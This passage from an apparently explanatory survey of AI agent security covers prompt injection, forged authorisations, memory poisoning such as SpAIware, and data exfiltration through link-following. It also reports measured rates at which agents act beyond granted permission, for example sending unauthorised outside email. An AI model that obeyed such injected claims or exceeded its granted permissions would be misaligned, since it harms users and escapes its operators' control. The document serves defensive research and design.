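Persuasion without forgery was less reliable. When the attacker was supposed to use only arguments, such as that silence would harm the user, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure cautiously because the attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed.

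### Permission that spreads

An agent can also misjudge what it has permission to do when nobody is trying to deceive it. In 300 further scenarios, a user let the agent act on one kind of request from a particular person, who later asked for something outside that permission. With no earlier requests to compare, the agents carried out the unauthorized one in 30% to 36% of cases. After up to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Seeing earlier requests therefore helps, though an attacker who takes part in those exchanges could use them to make a later request look normal.

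A single message can also contain two requests that need different permission. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague asked the agent to take an internal action that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and to email an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

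So the authorisation for one flow was also applied to the other. One explicit sentence mostly prevented this, but users seldom know in advance which sentence they will need.

### What the impossibility argument proves

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always claim something that, if true, would make the requested action appropriate. An agent that rejects such claims will sometimes reject a true one.

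A short theorem in their appendix makes the argument precise. Take two possible situations. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Suppose everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, including its memory and the results of any checks. Let p be the probability that it pays after observing this. Then:

P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the honest claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1

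At least one of these error probabilities must be ½ or more. Better training can change p, but not the sum of the error probabilities. A human clerk deciding on the same evidence would face the same trade-off.

The theorem depends on the two situations looking identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not prove such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier can remove the ambiguity. The word "always" in their title therefore depends on a further prediction that as agents become more autonomous, they will more often meet important claims they cannot check. This is plausible for an assistant that corresponds with strangers, but less so for one that pays refunds at a company that already keeps approval records.

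The theorem also leaves out how often each situation occurs and how much each error costs. Suppose a fraction q of such emails are false and, using invented costs, that a wrongly paid refund costs €400 and refusing an honest claim costs €10 in delay and annoyance. Paying then costs 400q on average, and refusing costs 10(1 − q). If the assistant can instead get a reliable answer from the department head for €1, paying is cheapest only when q is below 0.25%, and refusing is cheapest only when q is above 90%. Between those values, it should ask. If a wrong payment would cost €400,000, paying without asking makes sense only if fewer than one email in 400,000 is false. Attackers can also raise q once they learn that the assistant pays without asking.

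### What checks can recover

The simplest defense against the attack on Michelle would have been to check her sent mail. Mail systems normally keep sent messages, so ordinary code could have searched for the quoted reply and found nothing. The experiment gave the assistant a tool for sending mail but none for looking up old messages. The 96.7% figure therefore applies to an agent that can judge a forged quotation only by how plausible it looks.

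For refunds, a company could use signed approvals:

1. The department head approves the claim in the expense system, after logging in.
2. The system creates a record with the claim number, amount, account and expiry date, and signs it with a secret key.
3. Before paying, the payment tool verifies the signature and compares every field with the payment it is about to make.
4. After paying, it marks the record as used, so nobody can use it twice.

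The assistant can read the email and prepare the payment, but its judgment of the email no longer determines whether the money is sent. Genuine claims still go through, which is consistent with the theorem because the payment tool can now distinguish the two situations.

Signatures work especially well for approvals because signing is the act of approving. If the head signs "I approve claim 1234", the claim has the head's approval. But if a supplier signs "our bank account has changed", the signature shows only that someone with the supplier's key made the statement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness, and must not automatically confer trust.

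The checks have drawbacks. Everyone has to use the expense system, and an approval the head gives in the corridor doesn't count until somebody enters it. An attacker who takes over the head's account can create valid approvals. Each check also covers only the claims its designers thought of, and some claims, such as that a client is impatient, can't be checked against any record. The assistant can ask the user about those, but people who get too many requests may approve them without reading them.

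### Should companies treat agents like staff?

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble *social engineering*, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. In its example, an email follows up on restructuring materials that the recipient supposedly flagged at a recent meeting, and lists routine tasks. It then says the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system, which is really the attacker's server. In 2025 tests, the attack worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails about new employees. OpenAI concludes that filtering such messages is as hard as detecting lies, often without the necessary context.

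OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie about a missing refund, and some will make threats. The worker's employer sets rules but expects some deceptions to succeed, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would work under, and building those. In ChatGPT, one such control detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

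Comparing agents to staff is useful because a refund cap limits the loss no matter how the deception worked. But agents differ from staff in ways that affect which controls to use.

Agents can read things that people cannot see. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes web pages with instructions in invisible text or in the page's code, and servers that recognise a visiting agent and send it a different page. A supervisor who opens the same address sees nothing wrong. In one cited experiment on 280 web pages, instructions hidden in the code altered 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model.

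An agent can make only the checks its tools allow, whereas an employee can also phone the department head. The threat of dismissal, which may keep an employee to the rules, does not deter an agent. OpenAI's comparison also assumes a worker who wants to act on the employer's behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not assume this of the model, so it requires controls that hold even if the agent tries to get around them, for instance by splitting one large refund into ten small ones.

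An agent should have at least the controls a company would give an employee, and it often needs more, partly because it works faster. A limit of €400 per refund may be enough for a person who handles thirty claims a day, but an agent could pay thousands of refunds in an hour, so it also needs a limit on the total.

OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it notes that using one is not always feasible or affordable. Greater intelligence would help a model spot inconsistent stories and implausible requests, but not a well-made lie that matches everything the model can observe.

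### False beliefs that persist

A false claim can do more damage if the agent stores it. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets a false statement or an instruction into an agent's long-term memory, where it can influence later sessions even when the original document is no longer present.

Johann Rehberger, who also found the Copilot image leak, demonstrated this on ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack. A user asked ChatGPT to look at an untrusted web page, and text on the page led it to save an instruction as a memory. ChatGPT loaded its memories into every new conversation, so from then on it sent the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image.

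In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he demonstrated an attack that stole data across conversations. In September, OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left, but a web page could still write to memory at that point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the case as a failure to protect trusted storage. ChatGPT treated its memories as a record of the user's preferences, although outsiders could write them.

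Ordinary companies have also tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories as a form of advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, found over 60 days. A web page would offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how often this worked, and notes that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

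The button also makes the company's text look like the user's. The text arrives in the field where the user types, so a runtime that labels inputs by channel would record it as the user's request. A designer has to treat text from a link as the website's until the user has seen and confirmed it.

Franklin and colleagues list memory as one of six targets for attacks on agents, along with perception, reasoning, action, groups of agents and the human supervisor. Their paper describes attacks on groups of agents and on supervisors as more theoretical, although The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". The evidence for memory poisoning is much more direct. In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents without defences, poisoned memories shifted 55%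 to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Memories written from tool results or by other agents did more damage than those from user input.

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving memories more aggressively improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

Screening memories before storage does little against plain falsehoods. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on a memory product he helps build. The false memories were ordinary sentences. In one exchange, the assistant tells a user with 20 Spotify playlists that there are 15. The product's filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test but blocked none of 360 false memories. Although these made up 1.2% of the stored text, accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%.

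### The price of distrusting memories

Since the filter could not recognise false memories, Karunanidhi tried ranking memories by source. His system scores each memory by similarity to the question and adds a bonus if it came from a trusted channel. The bonus had no detectable effect. At the default setting, it could outweigh a similarity advantage of at most 0.175, but the false memories gained 0.32 by being worded like the question.

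A stronger penalty on untrusted memories worked against the attack but almost excluded those memories. It subtracted 0.245 points from their scores, while similarity to the question could add at most 0.45. To outrank a trusted memory, an untrusted one therefore had to be more similar to the question by 0.245 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. When most untrusted memories were harmless but the true answers came from trusted ones, the stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering their scores, but he has not built this.

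*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tests a different defence, in which the runtime asks the user before acting on an untrusted memory. Motwani ran six models as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. Each model faced 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Model sees source labels | Runtime enforces labels |
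|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted memory available and used one, it always used the trusted one. Labels alone failed mainly when no trusted memory was available. In those cases, Llama used the untrusted memory in 347 of 349 requests to act, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did.

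With enforcement, the attacks on Llama that still succeeded did so because the simulated user approved one false value in ten. When the user approved half of the false values, the attack success rate for Llama rose to 15%.

Even without an attacker, every model handled only 86% of requests correctly on its own with enforcement on, which was between 3 and 14 percentage points lower than with no defence. When a supplier's email contained a genuine new bank account, the system needed one exchange with the user before storing the account as the user's own statement. The 86% depends on the workload, in which 15 of 35 legitimate facts came from outside. A company whose facts mostly come from its own staff would see a smaller drop.

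Showing labels without enforcing them sometimes meant that models completed fewer requests on their own. Gemini completed only 70% because the system merged trusted and untrusted memories on the same subject. The merged entry took the lower level of trust and the earlier expiry date, so the model asked users for details they had already given.

Motwani did not adapt her planted texts to the defence, and her simulated user never rejected a correct value. Real attacks would probably succeed more often, and real users would make mistakes that the simulated one did not. Origin labels can be wrong from the start, as with the summary button, or change when an agent paraphrases an outsider's text. Karunanidhi cites work showing that attackers can make a claim look trustworthy by passing it through an agent's summaries or a trusted tool that repeats their text.

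### What to record about each input

Designers of an agent that can do harm should list the kinds of claim that could lead it to a harmful action. For each one, they should specify what would confirm it and what the agent may do until then. The finance assistant's list might begin like this.

| Claim in an email | What can confirm it | What the assistant may do until then |
|---|---|---|
| The department head approved this refund | A signed approval for the same claim, amount and account | Prepare the payment |
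| A supplier has a new bank account | The supplier, through contact details already on file | Store the account as unverified |
| The user has authorised the assistant to reply | The user, in a direct instruction to the assistant | Mention the claim in its summary |
| An important client will leave unless somebody replies today | Often nothing | Alert the user |

The record should keep format, origin and truth separate. If the assistant has verified an email's domain, it should store that fact, not a general "trusted" label. The origin label has to stay with the text when the text is summarized or saved to memory. Ordinary code should assign this label, because a model could lose it or an attacker could get the model to change it.

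Designers also need to decide who may raise a claim's level of trust, when an unconfirmed claim expires, and how to remove a source that turns out to be malicious. If the source is an email, deleting it does not remove the notes the assistant has already written based on it. In Motwani's system, withdrawing a source removes everything it influenced, which is possible only if every note records its sources.

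Tests should use pairs of cases with the same wording, where the claim is true in one and false in the other, and the evidence for each case is available where the assistant is supposed to look. Testers should report both the share of false claims that led to an action and the share of true claims that the assistant wrongly blocked, since an assistant that never paid anybody would have an attack success rate of zero. They should also report how often the assistant asked the user and how often the user approved a false claim.

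## Can permissions be kept minimal when tasks are given in ordinary language?

Designers can keep an agent's permissions small but seldom minimal, because what a task requires often depends on what the agent finds along the way. They can revoke permissions when the agent reads untrusted text, forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, generate a policy for each request, or ask the user. Each method either rules out some useful work or depends on a judgement that may be wrong.

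### Why a phone app is easier

The developer of an Android app knows what the app is for. A torch app needs the camera's light but not the user's contacts, and a reviewer can read the code to see why the app requests each permission. An app's purpose rarely changes after installation, so the developer can work out its minimum permissions once, in advance.

An agent has no such fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". Within the user's GitLab account, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written a policy that narrow before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to comment. The system could clear the context and derive a new policy from the second request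 alone, which is secure but makes the agent forget its earlier work. If the system keeps the context, text that outsiders wrote on the issue page may influence the new policy.

Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to set the permission. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a banking task from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in agents' everyday tasks. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. According to the notice, the rent will rise by 100, so the agent must change standing order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. The same file contains an injected instruction to redirect standing order 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account.

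Both changes use the same tool, so permission to use the tool allows both. A rule based on the request alone could let the agent change the rent amount but not the recipient of any payment. That would stop this attack, but not a forged notice that raised the rent to 2,000. To permit only the correct amount, the rule would have to take the figure from the file the attacker can write to.

### The confused deputy

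*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

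The classical remedy is a *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it. The compiler writes its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with the user's. This works because the compiler's code keeps the two capabilities separate, so each write uses the authority of whoever asked for it.

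An email assistant could use capabilities too, and a stranger who merely mentions the draft settlement would give the assistant no new authority. But the employee has already given it a capability to search the company's files, and the model chooses when to use that capability after reading the employee's request and the stranger's together. The resulting tool call does not reliably show whose words led to it. Capabilities can therefore limit what the assistant does for anyone, but they cannot make the model use the employee's authority only on the employee's behalf. That supports David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable".

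Ordinary logins have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would change the email assistant's powers as follows.

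| Action | Before reading any mail | After reading a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Search the company's files | Allowed | Blocked, because the stranger can't search them |
| Open the employee's other messages | Allowed | Blocked, because the stranger can't read them |
| Send mail in the employee's name | Allowed | Blocked, because the stranger has no right to |
| Show text to the employee | Allowed | Allowed, because the stranger can already write to the employee |

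To summarise twelve messages from different strangers, the company would have to run twelve separate sessions, with ordinary code fetching the messages and listing the summaries. The assistant could no longer notice that two messages concern the same dispute, look up a contract that one of them mentions, or answer the urgent ones. Its privileges would stay low while a stranger's email was in its context. They would also stay low in a fresh session given only the summary, because the summary may repeat the stranger's request.

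After reading a colleague's email, the assistant would keep more privileges, perhaps including the ability to search shared files. But the company would need a reliable way to identify the sender, and it would have to treat a forwarded message as coming from its original author. If a context contained text from several people, the assistant would keep only the privileges they all had.

The employee can recover some of the lost functions by making the decisions personally. After reading the summaries, the employee could choose two messages and ask for draft replies. The assistant would draft each reply in a separate session, reading only that message and having no send tool. The employee would then check each draft and send it. A company that wants the assistant to do more on its own needs a less strict rule.

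### Limits on combinations of powers

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. An attacker needs them all to steal data by prompt injection, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, the model's access to private data provides something to steal, and external communication lets the data out.

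Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, and that outward communication is usually the easiest to restrict. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released more widely in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests, but an injection can still distort an answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at elevated risk, since it makes the product less useful.

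Designers who restrict a tool can easily leave a route open by mistake. Claude's web-fetching tool could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

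Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea to cover harmful actions as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the one here.

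| Property removed | How the agent works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone else |
| B | It runs without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unsupervised replies to everyone else |

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also switch properties partway through. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

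The Rule of Two allows much more than the privilege-drop rule. An assistant that cannot send or change anything without approval, and so lacks property C, could read a stranger's email and then search confidential files. But the rule does not give an agent least privilege. An assistant that reads only trusted mail could still delete the wrong messages, and Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve. Starting a new session helps only if nothing untrusted carries over. If the assistant loads memories it wrote while reading strangers' mail, the new session has property A from the start.

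### Turning a request into a policy

A system could translate each request into a formal policy and have a reference monitor enforce it, instead of using the same restrictions for every task. For the summary of legal mail, the policy might allow the assistant to read unanswered messages in certain folders and forbid it to send anything.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes *mutual entailment* as the test of a correct translation. Let N be the request and any other rules in ordinary language, and let P be the formal policy. For every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

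P allows *a* in *s* if and only if N authorises *a* in *s*

The policy must allow everything that N authorises and nothing else. It would be too loose if it let the assistant send mail during the summary, and too tight if it hid a pending legal message because somebody had filed it in the wrong folder.

Meeting this test is difficult for three reasons:

- **Grounding.** The system needs definitions of words such as "pending", "legal" and "sensitive" in terms of things it can check. The request rarely supplies them.
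- **Checking.** Ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic comparison of N and P has to interpret N, and the interpretation may be wrong.
- **Synthesis.** The translator should come with a limit on how far P can differ from N, and it should update P as the task changes. Nobody has shown how to do this for open-ended requests.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the model that needs permission also writes the policy, a manipulated prompt could lead it to grant itself more authority. The system can avoid this by generating the policy before the agent reads anything from outside, but the policy may then omit a permission that only becomes necessary later. Alternatives include asking the user to approve or narrow a proposed policy, and preparing approved templates for common tasks. Approval requires effort from the user, and templates are less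 flexible.

*ActGov* (2026) addresses part of the problem by letting a model only propose rules, which a verifier checks before the agent starts work. One type of rule limits the agent to the minimum tools and resources needed for the user's original request.

### How accurate are generated policies?

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, report some of the most detailed results. Their system turns written access rules into policies in Cedar, an open-source language for such rules:

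1. A model breaks the written requirements into small conditions and links each one to the sentence it came from. A person or another model reviews them.
2. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into *floors*, which describe requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may allow.
3. A model writes a policy.
4. A verifier compares the policy with the floors and ceilings over all possible requests. If the policy fails, the verifier returns an example of a wrong decision, and the model tries again.

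In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, likewise found that even the strongest models often write policies that violate the intended rules.

Grounding made a large difference in a test on requirements for a healthcare system, where each method had to define its own vocabulary of users, actions and records. Direct generation used such broad terms that it could express 189 of 208 test requests but decided only 51 of them correctly. AutoCedar could express 181 and decided 179 correctly.

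The verifier cannot correct a misunderstanding that the reviewer has approved. In one example, a music app lets band members download an album's tracks. If the vocabulary gives users only a general "band member" role, members of any band can download the album, and no later check will detect the error. The correct version must link the album to its band and the band to its members.

These are also mostly standing rules, which are worth reviewing carefully because an organisation will use them many times. An employee who wants a quick summary is unlikely to approve a dozen conditions first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found the same tension in 21 proposed permission systems. None fully achieved low effort for the user, a formally grounded policy and deterministic enforcement together.

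Accuracy on written rules does not show how much unnecessary privilege an agent has during a task. Sharma and colleagues measure this directly. At each point in a task, they offer the defence possible tool calls that the task doesn't need and record which ones it would allow. Each call has a weight w based on the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or a third party. The score is

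leakage = (total w of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total w of unneeded calls offered)

For the rent task, one set of six unneeded calls has weights of 27, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the heaviest being a payment to the attacker. A defence that blocked everything except this payment would have a leakage of 27/36, or 75%, compared with 9/36, or 25%, for one that blocked only the payment. Sharma and colleagues also measure the share of necessary calls that get through.

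The researchers tested five defences. Agents using one defence completed 37 percentage points more of their tasks than agents using another, and their leakage was slightly lower, by less than 0.9 points. So a tighter policy need not make an agent less useful. Leakage also varied with the model that made the decisions, and even when the researchers repeated the same questions.

### The gap between a rule and its enforcement

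A policy with the right purpose can still fail if the system enforcing it checks the wrong thing. In the Claude Code leak described earlier, the approval rule was meant to stop data from leaving without the user's consent. The software checked the names of commands, but whether the network command leaked data depended on the address the agent gave it.

Moving the check to the network would not be enough by itself, because a network filter could see the address but might not recognize that part of it was a secret key. People state rules in terms such as "secret" and "outside the company", while the agent acts through commands, files and network requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a *semantic gap*. In older systems, several layers of software lie between the user's intention and the machine's operations, and each can apply the rules it has the information to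 check. An agent often turns a sentence directly into a command, without those layers in between.

Browser agents have the same problem, because a rule about mouse clicks does little to control what those clicks do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce. A request to post a comment looks much the same however the agent operates the page, but the website's developers still have to help explain what each request means.

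### Asking the user

The user knows better than any policy generator what the request meant, so the system can ask the user for approval just before it acts. Each approval is in effect a permission for one action. This works only if the user pays attention and the approval prompt contains the information needed to decide.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

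An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own alternative.

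Many users also turn permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

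Even a clear permission prompt may not give the employee enough information to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information needed may not be in the action itself. Suppose the employee lets the assistant share a folder with an outside firm, then an hour later lets it move the draft settlement into that folder. The second action gives the firm access to the settlement, but neither prompt shows this.

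### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Asking about more actions can make an agent less safe because every prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. As a rough illustration based on the testers' rejection rates, suppose an agent proposes sixty actions and a dangerous one comes near the end. A reviewer who sees them all has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If a filter shows the reviewer only five actions and includes the dangerous one 89% of the time, the early rejection rate of 17% applies, and the reviewer would still stop it only about 15% of the time (0.89 × 0.17).

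Users could instead write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

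| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 54% |
| Users write rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Fatigue cannot easily explain this, since the rule writers saw fewer prompts. Some may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study did not test that. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. The difference between that group and the model-screened group was not statistically reliable.

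Learning rules from users' past approvals has a different weakness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that treated such approvals as preferences would grant permissions the user never wanted.

### Letting a model approve

Since August 2026, Claude Code has used its automatic mode by default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier tool calls in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Text injected into a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence the review.

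In the 1,053-tester experiment, automatic mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests on real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has the same difficulty as a policy generator, because both must decide what an ordinary sentence permits.

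Later attacks by the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no added safeguards, so this test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

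Willison accepts that automatic mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent evidence. He doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of testing. Anthropic says the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

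*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises companies to require human approval only for actions with serious consequences. The email assistant could follow this advice by working in stages.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Read pending legal mail, with no file search and no sending | Which messages to answer |
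| Draft | Read one chosen message and the documents the employee selects, with no sending | Whether the draft is right |
| Send | Send the approved text to the approved address | Nothing further |

The employee no longer has to approve every search and file read, and sees the complete message and its recipient before approving a send. The drafting stage still breaks the strict privilege-drop rule, because the assistant reads a stranger's email alongside documents the stranger isn't allowed to see. The stranger's email could therefore lead the assistant to include a confidential detail in the draft, which the employee would have to notice before approving the message.

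## How much can rules enforced outside the model guarantee?

Rules enforced by ordinary code can guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action, provided that every action passes through that code and the rules forbid the right actions. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. But these rules can't ensure that the agent uses its permitted actions well. The strictest systems so far also complete far fewer tasks than unprotected agents.

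### The case for distrusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats a program that might be hostile. The model proposes actions, and a reference monitor outside the model allows or blocks each one.

Part of the case for enforcing rules outside the model is that adaptive attackers have broken most defences that depend on a model's own behaviour, and the most robust current models still fail occasionally. Better training would not solve this, because authorisation often depends on facts outside the text, as with the refund claims. As Bhattarai and Vu point out, even a perfectly aligned model that always tried to help could follow a helpful-sounding instruction from the wrong person.

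External rules also work regardless of why the model proposes something harmful. A send function that blocks confidential files from going to strangers will do so whether the model followed an injected instruction, made a mistake or contained a backdoor. The company can replace the model without redoing the security argument. Engineers can read the rules and tighten them without losing earlier protection, since removing one action from the permitted set never adds another. Retraining a model to resist one attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist others.

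A robust model still helps, because it proposes fewer bad actions and may avoid harm that the rule writers didn't anticipate. The argument is only that security should not depend on the model's robustness alone.

### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu describe a *command gate* that handles each action in three steps:

1. **Propose.** The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in the parameters. The email assistant's list might include reading a message, searching the files and sending an email with a given recipient and body. The model can't issue raw commands.
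2. **Decide.** Ordinary code computes an authorisation function σ from the action, its parameters and the circumstances, such as who the user is and where the data came from. The result is either "allow" or "deny".
3. **Execute.** If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real call. Otherwise nothing happens.

The theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, uses no language model, checks every action and contains no programming errors. Under those conditions, the system cannot execute an action that is missing from the list or for which σ returns "deny", no matter what the model outputs.

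The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. It is useful because engineers can examine a small program instead of predicting how a model with billions of weights will respond to every possible email. But real systems often violate these assumptions, especially when an agent can run shell commands.

The theorem does not show that σ expresses what the user or company wants (the translation problem from the previous section). It also does not rule out harm from actions that σ allows. If σ permits email to the company's law firm, the assistant could still send the firm the wrong draft.

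In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a PDF contains hidden instructions for an AI research assistant to email out a secret key. The gate blocks the email because the key came from a confidential source and nobody has approved its release. But releasing confidential data is itself one of the listed actions the model can propose. Unless the policy requires something the model can't supply, such as the user's confirmation, an injection could lead the model to propose the release first and then the email.

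Bhattarai and Vu set performance targets for their design, including a median delay of under 50 milliseconds per decision and a loss of under 10% in task success. They do not report measurements, so the evidence on performance has to come from other systems.

### Information-flow control, step by step

To refuse the email with the key, the gate needed information about where the key came from. Information-flow control provides this information. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels everything an agent reads and writes.

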